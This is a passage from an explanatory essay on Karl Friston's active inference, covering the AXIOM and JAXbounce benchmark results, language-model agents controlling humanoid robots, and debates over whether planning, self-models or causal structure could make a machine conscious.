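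The developers tested it on ten simple games of their own, with single-colour shapes and 10,000 steps of play per game. They compared it with two deep reinforcement learning systems known for learning from little data: BBF, which does not model its environment, and DreamerV3, which does. The table gives total reward averaged over ten runs.

| Game | AXIOM | AXIOM without information gain | BBF | DreamerV3 |
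|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −71 | −90 | −114 |
| Bounce | 27 | 8 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −7 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −32 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 190 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 200 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | 207 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 216 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 181 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −43 | −96 | −55 |

AXIOM beat both BBF and DreamerV3 in six games and tied with the better of them in two. Its developers describe it as better or on par in every game, but its average score was lower than both rivals' in Cross and Drive. AXIOM had at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. Both rivals improve with more play, so the results show how quickly each system learns, not the best score it can reach.

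Removing the information gain term, which is supposed to set active inference apart, raised the average score in eight of the ten games, although several differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The developers explain that curiosity can lead the agent into informative situations that lower its score, and 10,000 steps may be too few for curiosity to raise the score overall.

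Changes to the model mattered more. Without merging, the score fell from 190 to 45 on Gold and from 206 to 48 on Hunt. Setting the distance at which objects interact by hand raised the average score in nine games, but the developers had to tune it for each game. This fits Friston's view that the difficulty lies in the generative model. The developers say their main limitation is that they engineered AXIOM's basic assumptions about objects by hand, and they leave Atari and Minecraft to future work.

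### JAXbounce

AXIOM chooses from a short list of actions, like the buttons on a game controller, but a robot must control continuous movement. *JAXbounce* (Kaul, Klar and colleagues, 2026), published in October, presents a benchmark for this kind of control. A ball falls and the agent slides a small bat sideways to meet it. In the easiest scenario, the ball falls straight down at a constant speed. In the next, its speed is unknown, and in the hardest, it also travels at an angle. Each scenario has eight levels of noise, and each agent gets 30 trials per setting.

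One agent receives noisy positions for the ball and bat. It tracks them with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating hidden quantities, then simulates up to 400 random plans and takes the first action of the best one. Its only preference is to observe a collision between bat and ball. Kaul and colleagues compared it with a simple program that steers to where it calculates the ball will land. As noise and difficulty increased, the simple program missed more often, while the active inference agent coped better if it had enough plans and looked far enough ahead. Looking 100 steps ahead helped most in the hardest scenario.

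Another agent sees only a greyscale image, which a small neural network converts into positions. With a clean image of 16 by 16 pixels, the agent caught 93% of balls in the easiest scenario and 83% in the hardest. At 64 by 64 pixels, the rates were 83% and 33%. With the heaviest speckled noise, the rates for the smaller image fell to 33% and 10%. Planning by expected free energy did not make up for the network's errors, which Kaul and colleagues attribute to its having trained only on much weaker noise.

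These runs leave out the information-gain term because the agents already know how the ball and bat move. They test goal-seeking under uncertainty, which other planners can also do. A separate demonstration included the term, and the agent had to learn how much friction slowed its bat. Its estimate rose from 0.25 toward the true value of 0.35. Kaul and colleagues attribute this to a drive to learn, but they report no comparison with an agent that lacks the term, and the agent might have learned the friction through ordinary play anyway.

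The amount of computation required is another obstacle. With 300 plans of 100 steps each, a single trial of two and a half seconds of simulated play takes about 4.5 million passes through the generative model.

### The complaint in late 2026

Friston's description of machine learning no longer fits. General-purpose language models now work as agents that search for information, run programs and choose their next step based on the results. They can also control bodies. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested several of them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, published by Google DeepMind the same month, describes a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot ran the company's models. The robot picked and packed car parts on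 Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success, and neither this result nor the simulated one relied on active inference.

Friston was right that action matters, in the sense that developers have since worked hard on systems that act. But they mostly started with models trained on huge amounts of recorded data, the approach he criticised, and taught them to act afterwards. An agent can evidently choose its own data without scoring its plans by expected free energy.

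Learning from little experience is a more promising area for active inference, and AXIOM's results on six small games are the best evidence here. Physical skill may be another. De Vries wrote in March 2026 that a team of toddlers would probably beat the world champion humanoid robots at football. He argues that active inference suits machines that must act in real time with limited power and unreliable sensors, but he presents no benchmark comparisons and calls the engineering case "largely unvalidated".

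## Planning, self-awareness and conscious machines

Friston's recipe would give an engineer a machine that acts and plans, and Fridman asks whether the same ideas could also help define consciousness. Philosophers usually use that word to mean experience, such as what it is like to taste coffee. Self-awareness is narrower and means being aware of oneself as oneself. Friston defines neither on the podcast. He is not sure that he is "licensed to answer" and says that only a qualified philosopher could give a definitive answer. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* notes that the free energy principle makes no inherent claims about the character of consciousness. Friston's suggestions later in the interview therefore depend on further assumptions.

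### Viruses, ants and heaps of sand

Friston starts by saying that a virus has a form of agency, because it selectively finds hosts and cells to live in, but that it does not consider the future. An ant is "not quite as unconscious as a virus", since it seems to have a purpose and communicates with other ants while it forages.

Fridman hopes there is a line beyond which a being is conscious. Friston had assumed there was one until about four months before the conversation, when a philosopher taught him about vagueness. No single grain of sand turns a few grains into a heap, and "conscious" may be vague in the same way, in which case there was no first conscious animal.

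The comparison with a heap is open to doubt. Once we know how many grains there are and how they lie, we know everything about the heap, but someone who knew everything about an ant's nervous system might still wonder whether the ant feels anything.

Although the line is vague, Friston thinks some systems are closer to it than others. To be "a contender for a conscious artifact", a machine must move, and its model must cover the future consequences of its possible actions. It must then select one course of action, at which point Friston says "I've now got free will". He immediately qualifies this by saying the machine "looks as if" it is selecting among alternatives. Friston (2018), in *Am I Self-Conscious?*, makes the same argument and admits that it secures free will only "in a rather superficial fashion". The food-seeking cell would have free will in this sense when it chooses among its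 three plans. The argument does not address whether the cell could have chosen differently, which is what many disputes about free will concern.

Friston adds that planning does not get a system "quite as far as self-aware". He says most people he knows would deny that a goldfish is self-aware, argue about whether their favourite cat is, and agree that their mother is.

### Whether planning is enough

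In his 2018 essay, Friston goes further than in the podcast, calling consciousness "nothing more than inference about *my* future". He contrasts a virus with a vegan, whose model has "temporal thickness", meaning it extends into the past and future. This distinction also lets him deny that evolution is conscious, although he regards natural selection as a form of inference. Evolution selects among organisms that actually exist instead of simulating futures and choosing among them, as a planner does.

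As evidence, Friston points out that unconscious people respond only with reflexes, and that studies of minimally conscious patients often rely on imagined activities such as playing tennis. This supports a link between planning and consciousness in humans, but it does not show that planning produces consciousness. AXIOM, the game-playing program from the previous section, simulates many sequences of actions before it moves, so it would be conscious if planning were enough.

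Friston later co-authored a more cautious account with Whyte, Corcoran and colleagues, *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* (2024). They propose that a person's conscious experience changes only if the brain's beliefs about the world, the body or itself change. They describe active inference as "necessary, rather than sufficient" for such a change and accept that creatures without consciousness might also use it.

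Whyte and colleagues then argue that a belief must be able to guide a choice between alternatives to be conscious. It has to last longer than the moment-to-moment changes in sensation and be precise enough to tell the alternatives apart. The belief that a cup is on the table would qualify, while the brain's running estimate of the light at one point on the retina would not. The precision required depends on the task, so there is no fixed threshold, which fits Friston's remarks about vagueness. They consider this condition necessary and sufficient in humans and in animals with similar brains, but remain agnostic about very different systems, which leaves the question about machines open.

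Whyte and colleagues also simulated a person hearing tones while awake and asleep. The lower level of their model tracks individual tones and the upper level tracks longer patterns. In the awake simulation, a break in the pattern produced a late response at the upper level, like one that researchers record from the scalp. They then made the upper level's predictions about what comes next less certain, to mimic the low noradrenaline of sleep. The late response almost disappeared, but the early response to an odd tone survived, as in real sleepers. They acknowledge that this does not by itself explain why people lose consciousness during parts of sleep.

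Others who use the same mathematics disagree about whether consciousness requires planning. *Conscious active inference I* (2025) still distinguishes conscious agents from unconscious processes by their ability to take possible futures into account. In *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, Solms instead links consciousness to homeostasis, the regulation of the body's internal conditions, and to the brainstem nuclei that perform it. If Solms is right, an animal could have feelings without being able to plan.

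*Consciousness in active inference* reports a broader criticism, the "other systems argument". A theory of consciousness should be able to identify which systems other than awake humans are conscious. Critics say predictive processing, the family of theories that includes active inference, cannot do this because nobody has identified the computations that make a process conscious.

### A test of active looking

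*The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments designed to test whether active inference is necessary for changes in what people consciously see. The experiments use an illusion called motion-induced blindness, in which a still target at the edge of vision disappears from awareness while a pattern moves around it.

Participants report when the target disappears. In the active condition, they then look towards where they last saw it. In the passive condition, they keep their eyes still while the whole display moves along the path of an eye movement recorded in an active trial. The eye therefore receives the same images in both conditions. Participants press a button when the target reappears.

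If active inference matters, the target should reappear sooner in the active condition. Robinson and colleagues say that no difference, or a later reappearance, would be strong evidence against the theory. The second experiment removes the target as it nears the centre of vision, early enough that passive participants should miss it. The theory predicts that active participants will still see it.

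Friston designed the tests with proponents of two rival theories that deny active inference is necessary. One is integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the information a system generates as a whole, beyond what its parts generate separately. The other is neurorepresentationalism, which, like active inference, belongs to the predictive processing family. Data collection was under way when the protocol appeared in December 2025.

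A positive result would favour active inference only modestly, because rival theories predict either no difference or, with less confidence, a difference in the same direction. The theory also counts shifts of attention as actions, and people can shift attention without moving their eyes, so the experiments can reduce participants' active inference but not remove it. All the participants are conscious throughout, so neither outcome would show whether a machine that plans has experiences.

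### A self among others

Fridman suggests that complex planning requires self-awareness, because a planner must include itself in its picture of the world. Friston agrees and adds that an agent surrounded by others like itself has to infer "that it's me talking and not you talking", so its model must distinguish itself from them. An agent alone on Mars, or a feral child in the jungle, would not need to make this distinction.

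A made-up example shows how others create this need. An agent hears a sound like a voice, which could come from itself, a similar creature or the wind. The table gives the probability of each cause before and after the agent hears it.

| Cause | Probability that it sounds like a voice | Among others: before | Among others: after | Alone: before | Alone: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
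| Another creature | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| The wind | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.05 |

When another creature is present, the agent and that creature are equally likely to have made the sound. To tell which of them did, the agent needs more evidence, such as a record of having just moved its own vocal cords. When the agent is alone, it can be fairly sure that it made the sound. But its model still has to distinguish the agent from the wind, so the model needs to include a self even when there is no other creature to consider.

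In his 2018 essay, Friston acknowledges accounts in which a minimal sense of self begins with the body, including pain and gut feelings. A creature that had always lived alone on Mars would still have to tell whether it had moved its arm or something else had. *The Radically Embodied Conscious Cybernetic Bayesian Brain* quotes a similar argument that newborns' first task is to separate the sensations they cause from those they don't. The quoted passage then raises the question of whether making this distinction is enough for a minimal sense of self.

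The essay is also inconsistent about solitary planners. It says self-consciousness requires a model that can distinguish self from other, yet it concludes that planning "necessarily implies self-consciousness because I am the author of my actions". A planner that had never met another creature would lack self-consciousness by the first claim and have it by the second.

Friston, Da Costa and colleagues later derived a kind of self that does not depend on other creatures. Their paper *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) describes "strange" particles, whose active states do not directly affect their internal states. Such a particle can detect its own actions only through their effects on its senses, so it must infer them, as it infers everything else outside. In their view, this gives it "a sense of selfhood: the 'I' that follows beliefs about 'my' actions".

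Later in the paper they limit what this means, using a fish as an example. An observer sees the fish searching for food, but in the fish's own model the water carries it to where food enters its mouth, so it is unaware that it is acting. To recognise that it causes its own actions, the fish would need a deeper model that includes beliefs about how reliable its other beliefs are. They also use "sentience" to mean behaviour that depends on inference, which even a thermostat has in a weak form, so selfhood in this sense does not imply feeling.

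Friston's claim about Mars therefore holds only for one part of self-awareness. A solitary creature has no reason to represent itself as one of several similar creatures, but it still needs to distinguish its body and actions from everything else.

### Conversation as the highest case

Friston considers conversation the most sophisticated form of planning. A speaker has to know when the other person wants to listen or interrupt, which requires a model of the other person's model. Without such models, he says, he and Fridman would talk over each other. He thinks the need to model others also explains why people attribute human qualities to pets and build humanoid robots, because others are easier to understand if one assumes they are like oneself.

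Chatbots have since made fluent conversation with machines common. In an ordinary text chat, the software controls whose turn it is, so the language model does not have to work out when the user wants to speak. It may still have to infer what the user believes in order to answer helpfully.

Fluency is not enough to show whether it does so in the way Friston has in mind, because his criterion concerns the model inside the speaker. As with the dark room, an observer can always find prior beliefs that make a speaker's behaviour look like inference. In *Path integrals*, Friston and colleagues say that nobody can tell from outside whether such a description fits the internal workings. Researchers can record every internal state of a language model, but they still have to work out what those states represent.

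### From a self-model to experience

Even a detailed self-model might not come with experience. A robot vacuum cleaner that tracks its own position and battery level has a simple model of itself, but few people would conclude that it feels anything. *The Embodied Self, the Pattern Theory of Self, and the Predictive Mind* defines self-consciousness as having conscious experience and representing one's own states as one's own. It also allows for self-representations without experience. Friston's argument about other creatures explains why an agent would need a self-representation, but not why experience would accompany it.

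Friston comes closest to addressing this gap in the 2018 essay, where he discusses the "hard problem", the question of why physical processes give rise to experience. He argues that a version of himself without consciousness could not pose the problem, because posing it requires imagining how things could be different. But philosophers define a zombie as a being that behaves exactly like a person and has no experience, so it would write the same essays about consciousness. Friston's argument excludes zombies only if imagining alternatives always involves experience, which is the point in dispute.

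By 2025, Friston had changed his position on how consciousness and self-consciousness are related. The 2018 essay opens by asking whether self-consciousness is necessary for consciousness and answers yes. Laukkonen, Friston and Chandaria (2025), in *A beautiful loop*, instead propose three conditions for consciousness:

- The system has a model of reality, which determines what it can know or act upon.
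- Inferences compete to enter this model, and those that coherently reduce long-term uncertainty win.
- The system repeatedly shares the resulting beliefs throughout itself, which the theory calls epistemic depth.

Because of this sharing, the model comes to include the knowledge that it exists, which *A beautiful loop* describes as "distinct from self-consciousness". None of the three conditions mentions other creatures. *The Awareness-First Theory*, published in 2026, summarises the idea as a system that models its own predictive activity as well as the causes of its sensations. An engineer could try to build such a loop, but the objection to self-models applies too, because a system could represent its own predictions without having any experience.

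### Whether a simulation could be conscious

Friston talks to Fridman about building self-aware artefacts from "a robot and a computer" without asking whether the type of computer matters. Wanja Wiese, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, thinks it might. In *The neural correlates of consciousness under the free energy principle*, Wiese and Friston had proposed looking for computational correlates of consciousness, defined by the probabilities that brain states encode. Wiese accepts that the right computations may be enough for consciousness in living organisms but argues that a machine might need something more.

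To find out what that could be, Wiese lists four features of conscious organisms that a simulation on an ordinary computer would lack.

| Feature | In an organism | In a simulation | Necessary for a conscious machine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation | The particular body strongly constrains the computations | The same program can run on many machines | Probably not |
| Energy | The computations use little energy | The computations use much more | Probably not |
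| Causal flow | Inside and outside interact directly with the boundary | Every interaction passes through the processor | A serious candidate |
| Existence | The computations help to keep the organism alive | The computer's existence does not depend on them | Possibly, but this needs stronger assumptions |

Wiese doubts that the first feature is necessary, since consciousness may have evolved several times in very different bodies. Efficiency helps animals survive, but that is no reason to think experience requires it.

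The food-seeking cell shows what Wiese means by causal flow. In a living cell, the chemical acts on the membrane and the membrane acts on the interior. In a simulation, all three are numbers in the computer's memory. The processor reads one number, performs a calculation and writes another, so the numbers never act on each other directly.

Wiese admits that this difference may seem arbitrary and defends it with a thought experiment. In principle, surgeons could remove a brain made of silicon chips from one body and connect it to another. If one ordinary computer simulates both the brain and its surroundings, no separate piece of hardware corresponds to the brain, so there is nothing to remove. This is a real physical difference, but the thought experiment does not show that experience depends on it. The difference also depends largely on the level of description, since signals in a living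 brain pass through many intermediate steps too.

The argument does not rule out conscious machines. Ruhr University Bochum (2024) quotes Wiese as saying that artificial systems could have these features in principle, but that "large classes" of them, including computer simulations, do not. If causal flow is necessary, a language model on today's chips would not be conscious, however well it planned or conversed, because those chips also keep stored numbers separate from the circuits that process them. The same program might be conscious on hardware with the right causal structure.

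Biological naturalism, the view that consciousness depends on properties of living things, is less favourable to machine consciousness. *A beautiful loop* describes consciousness in terms of inference, which a machine might perform, whereas a biological naturalist would ask whether the machine is enough like a living thing. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, from 2025, acknowledges that nobody can yet say definitively whether AI could be conscious, because researchers do not agree on the minimum sufficient conditions. It argues that conscious AI is unlikely on current trajectories but becomes more plausible the more systems resemble brains or living things.
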